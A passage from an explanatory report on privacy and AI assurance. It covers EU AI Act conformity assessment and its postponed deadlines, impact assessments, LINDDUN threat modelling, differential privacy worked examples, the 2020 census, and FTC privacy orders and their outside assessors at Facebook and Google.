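The Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the legal requirements before they go on the market. National authorities designate outside assessors, called notified bodies, to carry out these checks, but under the Act as adopted in 2024, most developers of stand-alone systems assess their own. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants examines its own system and documentation and signs a declaration.

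Biometric systems, such as those for remote face recognition, are the main exception. Their developers need a notified body unless they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, European technical standards that create a legal presumption of compliance. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through the product's existing approval procedure, which often involves an outside body. General-purpose models, even the most capable, need no conformity assessment. The Act therefore creates less work for third-party auditors than its length and reputation suggest.

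Notified bodies also have few standards to work from. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write standards for high-risk AI systems, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. Like Tern's certificate, that standard covers the organisation rather than its product.

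The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and instead points developers to the code of practice. The code carries no presumption of conformity, as European Parliament Research notes. A developer that follows it must still show the regulator that it has met the Act.

### What applies in December 2026

The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the original rules would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main dates are now as follows.

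| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibited uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement against developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions; labelling of AI-generated content by some older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software |
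| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products |

The prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026 cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They restrict what companies may sell but create no standing role for an officer or auditor.

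Developers of general-purpose models have had binding duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But the accountability framework, the assignment of human oversight and the conformity assessments are all part of the postponed high-risk rules. A company that sells hiring software in December 2026 doesn't yet have to comply with any of them.

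Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, a problem that later deadlines don't solve. The postponement creates a different problem for people who want to make a living from AI assurance. Companies preparing for the GDPR had a fixed date, 25 May 2018, and the privacy association's membership surged around then. The AI Act's date for stand-alone high-risk systems has already been pushed back sixteen months, so a company deciding whether to hire now has some reason to wait.

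## The shared methods that made privacy an engineering job

A data protection officer who objects to a product has to explain to its engineers what could go wrong and what would fix it. Between 2006 and 2018, privacy staff gained several shared methods for doing this. Impact assessments and threat modelling are procedures for finding and recording risks. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what published statistics can reveal about any one person.

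### An impact assessment, step by step

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. Organisations can choose their own method, but in March 2026 the EDPB adopted a common template for recording the results and put it out for consultation. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) describes each part. If Tern wanted to train its next model on patients' messages, its assessment would go roughly as follows.

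1. **Describe the use.** Tern lists the data, the purpose and everyone who will have access, and traces the messages from collection to deletion.
2. **Check the legal basis and the safeguards.** Messages about health are sensitive data, so Tern needs a specific legal exception to use them. It records whether each safeguard is planned, partly in place or working.
3. **Identify harm that could occur even if everything works as designed.** For example, patients may stop telling their doctor things if a company will reuse what they write.
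4. **Test necessity and proportionality.** If made-up messages would train the model equally well, Tern doesn't need the real ones. If it does need them, it must still show that the benefits outweigh the intrusion.
5. **Identify what could go wrong.** Tern considers software bugs, curious employees and outside attackers, and rates the likelihood and severity of each risk.
6. **Add safeguards and rate the risks again.** The risk that remains is the residual risk.
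7. **Record advice.** Tern writes down what its data protection officer recommended and what it did in response. Where appropriate, it also asks patients or their representatives.
8. **Decide.** Tern can abandon the plan, consult the regulator, go ahead, or go ahead on stated conditions. A responsible official, such as the chief executive, approves the assessment.

The ratings are less exact than they look. Suppose Tern uses four-point scales and rates a leak of identifiable messages 4 for severity and 3 for likelihood, which multiply to 12. It then removes names, limits access to five engineers, and lowers the likelihood rating to 1, which brings the score down to 4. The calculation doesn't show that a leak has become three times less likely, and another team might have rated the original likelihood 2. The EDPB also allows severity to override the multiplication, since a risk with extremely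 serious consequences may be unacceptable however rare it is.

The written record is more useful than the score. A regulator can read it and see whether Tern ever considered made-up messages, and whether it had evidence for rejecting them.

### LINDDUN applied to a car-charging service

Threat modelling means going through a system's design piece by piece and listing the ways it could cause harm. Security engineers did this first. The best-known version for privacy is LINDDUN, which researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium helped create in 2011. Its name comes from the initials of seven types of threat.

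Published examples of LINDDUN's use are rare. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling* (Langthaler, Eibl and colleagues, 2025) applies a simplified version to a small service for charging electric cars in an Austrian energy community, where neighbours trade electricity with one another. The service would charge cars when the community expected to have spare power. To forecast this, it needed prompt, detailed readings from each household's electricity meter, which can reveal people's habits. The paper compares a design in which the community makes the forecast with one that sends the readings to an outside company.

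None of the team's three members had used LINDDUN before. They first drew a diagram of how data flowed from the meters through each household's energy software to the community's system and the forecaster, and marked the points where it passed to someone less trusted. They then went through a deck of cards, each describing one threat with questions and examples, and checked whether each threat applied. The full deck has 35 cards and typically takes a group several hours.

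| Threat type | Meaning | Result for the charging service |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting data to learn more about someone | Readings could build a profile of a household |
| Identifying | Learning whose data it is | Readings included meter identifiers |
| Non-repudiation | Leaving people unable to deny an action | Present, but billing requires it |
| Detecting | Inferring someone's involvement by observation | Diagram too coarse to tell |
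| Data disclosure | Collecting, keeping or sharing too much | Finer readings than necessary, and no deletion |
| Unawareness | Failing to inform people or give them control | No notice, privacy settings or means of correction |
| Non-compliance | Departing from law, standards or good practice | Diagram too coarse to tell; used as a checklist |

The main remedy was to add up the households' readings before sending them out, since the forecaster needed only the community's total consumption. The team also proposed letting residents choose how detailed their readings were and delete stored data. The team had to rely on what it already knew about privacy technology for these remedies, because the cards didn't supply them.

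Langthaler and colleagues judged the method a success because it showed that the outside forecaster was worse for privacy. However, the cards turned up the same threats in both designs. The team called linking and identifying a problem only in the outside design because it had assumed from the start that the community could be trusted with the readings. A resident who didn't want the neighbours to know when she was away might disagree. A more convincing result is that three technically minded people found threats they hadn't expected by using the cards, especially residents' lack of information and control.

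In a 2014 evaluation, LINDDUN's developers compared participants' results with a reference solution. The threats that participants listed were mostly correct, but the lists were incomplete. A team can therefore use LINDDUN to find problems, but can't treat a finished list as proof that there are no others.

### Three objectives for engineers

Security engineers have long organised their work around confidentiality, integrity and availability. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, wanted an equivalent for privacy. Brooks, Garcia and colleagues (2017), in *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems*, also known as NIST report 8062, proposed three objectives:

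- **Predictability** means that people, and those who run the system, can make reliable assumptions about what happens to personal data. Tern would fail if patients thought only their clinic read their messages.
- **Manageability** means that staff can change, delete or selectively disclose data in fine detail. Tern would fail if it could delete a clinic's whole archive but not one patient's messages.
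- **Disassociability** means that the system processes data without connecting it to individuals or their devices, except where its operation requires this. Tern needs to know who a patient is to deliver a reply, but not to count how many messages arrive on Mondays.

Security methods miss some privacy problems because they are designed to find intruders. A smart meter that records when a family is at home may be working as its designers intended. Brooks and colleagues replaced the "threat" of security work with a "problematic data action", meaning anything a system does with personal data that causes a problem for someone. An engineer estimates how likely each data action is to cause a problem for a typical person, and how bad the problem would be.

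The objectives can make a vague duty testable. An agency could check whether users understood its privacy notice, instead of only recording that the notice exists. The severity of harm is harder to measure, because people differ in what embarrasses or frightens them. Brooks and colleagues suggest using the agency's own legal costs or loss of reputation as a proxy, but these could be small even when the harm to one person is great. They also acknowledge that measuring how well privacy controls work needs further research. The law firm Hunton quotes NIST as saying that the report moved privacy "one step closer" to being "more science than art", which was a suitably modest claim.

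NIST later combined the objectives with LINDDUN. In NIST's *Question 2*, analysts examined nine data flows in a laboratory that sequences genomes. In the first, a clerk hands a biological sample to a technician. Colleagues who know which disease the technician studies could link the donor to it. At another step, the laboratory replaces the donor's name with a code, but the genome is so distinctive that it could still identify the donor.

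The analysts then described possible attacks and kept those that matched a LINDDUN threat and undermined at least one objective. All ten attacks listed for the example met both conditions. The analysts may have chosen realistic attacks to begin with, but because none were removed, the example gives little evidence that this filter can separate realistic attacks from unrealistic ones.

### Differential privacy and a count of 40

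Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients wrote about depression last month. Someone who knows about every patient except Ana could work out from the exact number whether she did. The clinic can prevent this by adding random noise to the number. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, determines how much noise the clinic needs.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be a randomised procedure that produces an answer. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

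Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Any answer must therefore be almost as likely without Ana's data as with it. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the two probabilities can differ, and a smaller value gives more privacy.

The clinic first needs the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the answer. NIST explains that this is always 1 for a count of people, because adding or removing someone changes the total by at most one. The clinic then draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by epsilon, so an epsilon of 0.5 gives a scale of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

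If the published answer is 43, it is 3 away from the true count of 40 and 4 away from 39, the count without Ana. The likelihood of Laplace noise falls exponentially with distance divided by scale. With a scale of 2, the likelihoods of publishing 43 with and without Ana are therefore in the ratio e^(−3/2) to e^(−4/2), which makes 43 e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with her as without her. The two distances cannot differ by more than 1, so no published answer can give a higher ratio.

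This ratio also limits what an observer can learn. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana is in the count can become at most 62% sure after seeing the answer. The table shows how the limit changes with epsilon.

| Epsilon | Noise scale | 95% of answers fall within | A 50% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 of the true count | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 62% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 73% |
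| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 99% |

Privacy losses add up across releases, as NIST notes. If the clinic answers two such queries at 0.5 each, the total loss is 1.0, and the observer's 50% suspicion could rise to 73%. If it answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, an observer could average the answers and typically get within about 0.3 of the true count. The total loss would then be 50, and the guarantee would be almost worthless. The clinic therefore needs to set a privacy budget and stop answering queries when it runs out.

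The guarantee holds whatever else the observer knows and however powerful their computer is. Few other privacy methods can offer this. But it covers only the published answers, so it doesn't help if someone steals the original messages. It also doesn't prevent conclusions about Ana that people could draw without her data. If the statistics show that most patients on a certain drug become depressed, anyone who knows she takes it can infer that she will probably become depressed too.

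The mathematics also doesn't determine what the clinic should protect. If the clinic counts messages instead of patients, and Ana may have sent 30, protecting all of them requires noise with a scale of 60, fifteen times what it would need to protect two. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, Google published data on searches for medical symptoms with an epsilon of 1.68, but that figure covers only one user's searches on one day. For someone who searched every day for a month, the daily epsilons could add up to about 50.

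### The 2020 census and the choice of epsilon

The US Census Bureau had to make these choices for the whole country. By law, it can't publish data that identifies an individual. It also supplies states with population counts for areas as small as a city block, which they use to draw electoral districts.

According to *Formally Private Case Studies*, the Bureau reported an epsilon of 17.14 for the 2020 census file on people, with an allowance of one in ten billion for exceeding the limit. The Bureau used noise from a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution rather than the Laplace distribution, but epsilon has much the same meaning. At 17.14, the ratio in the definition can reach about 28 million, which would allow an observer to go from a 50% suspicion to near certainty. This is a worst case across the file's many tables, and a real attacker might learn far less. But the formula alone can't reassure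 anyone at that value, so the Bureau also needs evidence from simulated attacks.

The Bureau accepted such a high value because users wanted accurate figures for small areas. An error of 3 people is trivial in a county of 20,000, but it is 15% of a block of 20. Less noise helps the people who draw districts or plan a school, but it gives less protection to a family that is the only one of its ethnicity on the block. Mathematics can describe this trade-off exactly, but people have to decide how much accuracy to give up for the family's privacy.

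In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, restricted how its statistical agencies protect the data they publish. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department of Commerce, 2026), forbids adding noise, according to *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a statement that other leading researchers also signed. Agencies must instead make figures coarser, for instance by rounding them or combining categories, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban also covers older methods, including swapping records between households, which the Bureau had used in the census since 1990.

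Coarser figures can still reveal information about individuals. In an example adapted from Dwork, North Bend and South Bend each have one brewery and one bottling company. The government publishes only combined numbers of employees: 17 in North Bend, 28 in South Bend, 32 in the two breweries, and 20 in the two companies with public shareholders, which are North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler. All four companies together employ 45 people, so the other two, North Bend's bottler and South Bend's brewery, employ 25. Adding the figures for North Bend and the breweries gives 49, which counts North Bend's brewery twice and those other two companies once. Subtracting their 25 employees leaves 24, twice the number at North Bend's brewery, which therefore has 12.

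Dwork has a stake in the method she helped invent, and she attributes the order to politics. One group that supported a ban had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from the census. But others share her concern about the substance of the order. Johnson and Bowen say in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order would bring methods closer to those of the 1980 census, methods the Bureau had shown to be inadequate by simulating attacks. APDU, an association of data users, warned in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) that the result would be less privacy, less usable data or both.

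According to *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026), Census leaders said at an August 2026 conference that they were not discontinuing any products, but they couldn't avoid the trade-off between accuracy and privacy. Rounding a block's population to the nearest ten also makes it less accurate, but with rounding, nobody can state a limit on how much privacy is lost through the published tables.

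### How the methods spread

Universities and professional bodies gave people ways to learn these methods. Carnegie Mellon University opened a master's programme in privacy engineering in 2013, and the computing association USENIX held its first conference on privacy engineering practice in 2019. LINDDUN became part of ISO 27550, an international standard on privacy engineering, according to the Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*. Anyone can download the LINDDUN cards.

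Differential privacy spread partly as software. Google released its library as open source in 2019, so developers no longer have to write their own code to generate the noise, a task that is easy to get subtly wrong. Knowing how to write that code is the kind of "easily programmed" knowledge that Wilensky thought too narrow to support a profession. Developers still have to choose epsilon, the limit on privacy loss, and decide whether it applies to a single message, a day of someone's activity or all of a person's data.

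Buyers need some of this knowledge too. A vendor might promise that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone, and NIST acknowledged that a lack of standards made such claims hard to judge. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, offers guidance on judging them and comes with working code.

### What engineers do in practice

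Many engineers who handle personal data don't use these methods. About 240 people attended a NIST privacy workshop in April 2014, and more than 100 others watched online. According to Brooks and colleagues, participants described a communication gap between legal staff, engineers and product managers, and blamed it partly on the lack of a shared vocabulary and tools. The participants had chosen to attend, so probably few were engineers with no interest in privacy.

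Interviews help explain the gap. In *Privacy by Designers*, Hadar, Hasson and colleagues (2018) interviewed 27 software developers and found that they used the vocabulary of data security to talk about privacy. The developers worried more about outsiders getting in than about what their own company did with the data. In *Engineering Privacy by Design*, Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich (2019) interviewed six senior engineers, who generally felt little responsibility for privacy. They tended to leave it to lawyers, whom they found frustrating to deal with. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the same complaint had come up at NIST's much larger workshop.

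The specialists Samarin and colleagues interviewed had the job of translating legal rules into product requirements. Shared methods gave them something besides a lawyer's opinion to bring to a design meeting. For example, a data-flow diagram lets an engineer point to exactly where a household's readings leave the community.

Only a small part of this work rests on guarantees that an outsider can measure. An auditor can read the clinic's code, confirm that the noise has a scale of 2 and check that the queries stay within the budget. She can also search Tern's database for messages that it should have deleted after ninety days. Another competent auditor should get the same results. But no test can show that a LINDDUN team found every threat, that Tern gave the right severity to a leak, or that 17.14 was the right epsilon for the census. For these judgments, privacy engineers follow known steps,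 write down their reasons and let others challenge them. AI assurance can borrow these procedures, but it has no comparable guarantee for alignment.

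## American privacy orders, their penalties and their outside assessors

Shared methods helped privacy engineers find problems, but their employers still had to pay for the work and accept the delays it caused. Because the United States had no general privacy law, much of the pressure on American companies to do so came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency. Its orders against Google and Facebook required each company to run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to review it. The programmes created jobs, but the assessors' favourable reports meant much less than the public had reason to expect.

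### From a broken promise to a 20-year order

The FTC enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices, which lets it act when a company breaks its privacy promises. A first case rarely costs the company money unless customers have lost some. Usually the company settles and accepts an order that governs its future conduct. If it then violates the order, the government can seek a penalty for each violation without proving that anyone suffered harm.

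Google accepted such an order in 2011, after the FTC alleged that it had used deceptive tactics and broken its privacy promises when it launched the social network Google Buzz in 2010. Google agreed to set up a comprehensive privacy programme and, as the FTC put it, to "have audits conducted by independent third parties" every two years for 20 years. Each later violation could cost up to $16,000, according to the legal commentary *Google-FTC Settlement Demonstrates the Privacy Risks of Generating Buzz*. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

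Facebook's order became final in August 2012. The FTC (2012) had charged that Facebook told people they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. Like Google's, the order required a privacy programme and an outside review every two years. The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies, signed in September 2026, similarly combines internal teams with outside auditors.

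### What PwC checked at Facebook

Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), whose first review covered the 180 days to February 2013. In the letter accompanying the report, Facebook (2013) told the FTC that a team of thirteen had spent fifteen weeks at its headquarters and held more than 65 meetings. The team included Certified Information Privacy Professionals, who hold the privacy association's oldest certificate. The main problem was evidently not a lack of effort or credentials.

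The problem was what PwC had agreed to assess. Facebook's managers asserted that the company had a privacy programme based on "Company-specific criteria" and that its controls gave reasonable assurance of protecting users' information. A control is a procedure, such as privacy training for new staff, meant to reduce a risk. PwC tested the controls and gave its opinion on the managers' assertion. It took no responsibility for whether Facebook complied with privacy law.

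By 2015 the programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls, according to letters from Facebook (2015) and PwC. The FTC had asked how the latest review dealt with companies Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", for Facebook to forward to the FTC. It said it had left out affiliates that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. Two years later the FTC asked much the same question about the next report. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that sued to obtain these records, says the agency accepted the replies without further inquiry.

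Meanwhile a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, had collected Facebook data through a survey app. About 270,000 people used the app, but it also gathered information about their friends, which is how Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million people. EPIC points out that PwC's report for 2013 to 2015 covers the period when Kogan built the app and collected the data, and its report for 2015 to 2017 the period when Facebook found out. Both reports were favourable. According to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), PwC wrote in the later report that the controls were working with "sufficient effectiveness", and based this opinion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion".

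For example, one of Facebook's controls required app developers to agree to its policies before they could get certain kinds of data. A developer could agree, collect the data and pass it on in breach of the policies, and an assessor who checked for the agreement would find that the control had worked.

The public copies of the reports are heavily redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether Facebook told PwC about the transfer. Either it did, and PwC didn't think the transfer serious enough to change its conclusion, or Facebook was able to withhold the most important fact of the two years under review.

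The FTC could also demand documents from Facebook itself. But it didn't charge Facebook with any violations between 2012 and 2018, according to EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*. William Kovacic, a former Republican commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this sort of oversight "on the cheap".

### Megan Gray's criticism

In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018), a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, found that Google and Facebook had both chosen to buy an "attestation", a review in which an accountant gives an opinion on management's claims. This can become circular, because managers assert that they have a reasonable privacy programme and the assessor certifies, on the basis of that assertion, that they do.

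Google's assessor evaluated seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme, staff who worked on it, a process for assessing risks, and contracts with outside firms capable of protecting privacy. A company could satisfy all seven and still collect far more data than its users realised.

Gray quotes a security expert who distinguishes an assessment from an audit. An assessor of password security checks that the company has a strong password policy, while an auditor tries to set up an account with a weak password to see whether the system refuses it. Another expert compares attestation to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. In the earlier Tern example, the clinics set the standard by demanding that its software catch 98% of emergencies. If Tern's managers had only asserted that they had a procedure for reviewing missed emergencies, an assessor could have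 given a favourable opinion after reading the procedure and looking at some completed forms.

Accountants draw the distinction less sharply, because they treat an attestation as one type of audit. PwC also examined evidence and tested controls rather than just taking Facebook's word. Gray's more damaging criticism is that management chose the criteria. She found no sign that the assessors had mapped where personal data went or checked whether users understood what they had agreed to. Google's first report covered the period of the Safari tracking, but its public version doesn't mention the tracking.

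The FTC's orders left the quality of the assessors' work largely to the profession. They required an independent professional who used procedures and standards "generally accepted in the profession". The American accountants' institute had rules for examining evidence in an attestation, but those rules didn't supply a standard for privacy. The institute had also helped write a detailed set of privacy principles. It only recommended them, so an assessor who ignored them could still meet the professional standard. Facebook said it had used the principles as a guide, though Gray found little trace of them in the criteria Facebook wrote.

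The FTC had promised the public a stronger check. In 2011 James Kohm, its head of enforcement, said it didn't want an auditor who would "just rubber stamp" a company's procedures. After the Cambridge Analytica story broke, an FTC spokesman responded to criticism from Kovacic by saying the commission believed its privacy audits "work". PwC's view seems to have been closer to Gray's. According to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, PwC appeared to concede to the New York Times that companies could set the terms of their own assessments.

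Gray called her paper a work in progress, and she had only the redacted reports, so the hidden pages may describe better tests than the ones she saw. Even so, the spokesman didn't explain in his reply how a review could work if it missed an event of that size.

Gray proposed that the FTC choose and direct the assessors while the companies paid for them. She also wanted the agency to state that a favourable assessment is no defence. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen had argued otherwise in 2015, when she dissented in a case against LifeLock, an identity-protection company. She said the agency shouldn't fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. On that view, a weak assessment that misses a problem also makes it harder for the FTC to punish the company.

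### The 2019 order

In July 2019 the government accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order. According to the FTC, Facebook had misrepresented how far users could control their privacy and what information it gave to third parties, and had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. The company settled for $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for 2018, without admitting or denying the allegations.

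No formula produced Facebook's $5 billion penalty. By 2018 the maximum was $41,484 per violation, but the total depended on what a court counted as a violation. Counting each day of a single year-long failure would have capped the penalty at about $15 million, while counting each of the 87 million people affected would have capped it at about $3.6 trillion. The commissioners who approved the settlement thought it "highly unlikely" that any judge would have imposed a penalty close to $5 billion. Meta (2024), as Facebook has been called since 2021, later quoted that passage against the agency. Facebook probably settled more because a trial was unpredictable than because of the statutory maximum.

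The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) changed the outside assessment in ways that addressed much of Gray's criticism. The new terms took effect in April 2020, after a court approved them.

| | Under the 2012 order | Under the 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the assessor | FTC | FTC and a committee of independent directors |
| What the assessor reviews | Criteria and controls written by Facebook | Each duty listed in the order |
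| Use of management's claims | Basis of the opinion | Can't be the main basis of any finding |
| Required detail | How the controls meet the order | Also any gaps, and why the evidence is sufficient |
| Reports to the FTC | First report, then others on request | Every report |

The 2012 order already gave the FTC power to approve the assessor, according to EPIC (2018). But approving a competent firm had done little good when Facebook could set the criteria. The 2019 order also requires Facebook to tell the assessor all material facts. The assessor must keep its documents for five years and give them to the FTC on request, and can't withhold any as confidential. The programme under review now expressly includes WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2014.

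The order requires the company to have a privacy committee of independent directors, which meets the assessor at least once a quarter without management present. The committee must also approve the compliance officers who run the privacy programme, and only a majority of its members can remove them. On its own, the GDPR does not give a data protection officer this protection against dismissal for reasons unrelated to the officer's tasks, though a compliance officer has to run the programme as well as judge it.

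Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the compliance officers must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. A false certification exposes them to personal civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC (2019). They may rely on their own knowledge, statements from the staff in charge and specified internal reports. Executives are therefore probably safe if they sign in good faith because of a subordinate's mistake, but not if they sign knowing of a serious breach.

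### What happened when the assessor found problems

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order, covering six months to April 2021, and was much more critical of the company than PwC had been. Swift (2021), in *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*, reports that Protiviti considered the new framework "appropriately comprehensive" but found significant gaps in it. In a later article, *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, Swift (2021) judged the assessment so heavily redacted that no outsider could tell whether Facebook was fully complying.

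In May 2023 the FTC cited these gaps as evidence that Meta had broken the settlement, by then known as the 2020 order. It proposed new restrictions, including a ban on making money from children's data, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Another proposed term would have stopped Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. The commentary *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023) objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". The term would have given the assessor, a private firm paid by Meta, a power that no data protection officer has.

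Meta replied that a gap in a programme doesn't make the whole programme ineffective, and that other federal agencies recognise the difference. It also argued that using the assessment in this way would damage the FTC's later efforts. Meta had an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection has some force, because a company that expects candid findings to bring new restrictions has a reason to choose a gentler assessor and tell it as little as the order allows. Yet if a bad report has no consequences, the company has little reason to fix what the assessor finds. Fixed deadlines for repairs, with penalties only for missing them, might reduce this conflict. Gray had pointed to an order of this kind from another agency, under which the company had to submit a repair plan with its audit.

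The effect on employment is easier to see. Meta had a few hundred people working mainly on privacy in its product, engineering and operations teams at the end of 2019, and more than 3,000 four years later, according to its *Privacy progress update*. According to a later version of the page, Meta had spent more than $8 billion on the programme since 2019, which is more than the penalty (Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*). These figures come from Meta, which chose which jobs to count. European law was also adding to its privacy work in those years. But the 2012 order had been in force for seven years by 2019, and the large expansion came only after Meta had paid the penalty for breaking it.

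### TRUSTe's seal

Companies had been buying outside assurance about privacy long before these orders. TRUSTe was founded in 1997, and websites that met its privacy requirements paid to display its seal. TRUSTe told consumers on its own site that it rechecked every certified company each year. In 2014 the FTC charged that it had skipped the yearly recheck more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The agency also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

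The FTC pursued TRUSTe, the firm that sold the assurance, under the same law against deceptive practices that it had used against Facebook. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed recheck. PwC, by contrast, wasn't a party to the Facebook order and paid nothing under it.

Even if a certifier rechecks sites on time, its seal can mislead if the requirements are easy to meet. Benjamin Edelman, an economist, tested this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). Well-known, reputable sites gain little from a seal because people already trust them. Dubious sites have more to gain, and they can get the seal if the certifier checks loosely. Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites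 without it.

Most sites with the seal were therefore fine, and Edelman's figures don't show that getting it made any site worse. SiteAdvisor also measured something slightly different from TRUSTe, whose requirements concerned how sites handled personal information. Still, a visitor who took the seal as a sign of a safer site would have been wrong on average. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. Sites with a rival seal from BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so the problem seems to be lax checking rather than seals themselves.

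### European fines

European regulators can fine an organisation for breaching the GDPR without first obtaining an order and waiting for the organisation to break it. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €7.1 billion in fines from May 2018 to January 2026 in its annual *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey*, including roughly €1.2 billion in 2025.

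A few very large cases account for much of the total. About a sixth of it comes from the largest fine, the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Facebook users' data to the United States. Companies have appealed against many of the big fines, so regulators have collected far less than they have announced. The FTC's $5 billion penalty was worth about €4.5 billion at the time, nearly two thirds of everything European regulators imposed in more than seven years.

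The privacy association's membership surged around May 2018, before regulators had imposed a large fine. The threat of penalties, a fixed date and the duty to appoint an officer were enough. This suggests that a credible threat of liability could also start hiring in AI assurance, for instance through California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. But it wouldn't guarantee that companies hire people who can find the problems that matter.

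### When an individual is liable

A fine on a company falls mainly on its shareholders. The case of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, shows when an employee can be punished too. In 2016 the FTC was investigating Uber's data security after an earlier breach, and Sullivan testified under oath about the company's practices. Ten days later, hackers told him they had obtained more of Uber's data. They had taken records on about 57 million passengers and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

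Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its "bug bounty" programme, which normally rewards researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber didn't tell the FTC, and the breach became public only in November 2017, after a new chief executive had dismissed Sullivan.

In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The appeals court rejected this argument and upheld the conviction in March 2025.

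Prosecutors charged Sullivan for concealing the breach, not for failing to prevent it, and he would have faced no such charges if Uber had promptly reported what the hackers took. The case therefore didn't make security officers personally responsible for every breach, as many had feared. But prosecutors charged no executive senior to him, which gives staff in his position reason to insist that decisions about disclosure go to the company's lawyers and board in writing.

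The same line would probably apply to someone who tests AI systems. If Tern's safety lead honestly reported that the software caught 94% of emergencies and the company released it anyway, her position would be very different from Sullivan's. It would be much closer to his if a regulator were already investigating Tern's missed emergencies and she paid a tester to sign a statement that there had been none.

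## New York City's audits of hiring software

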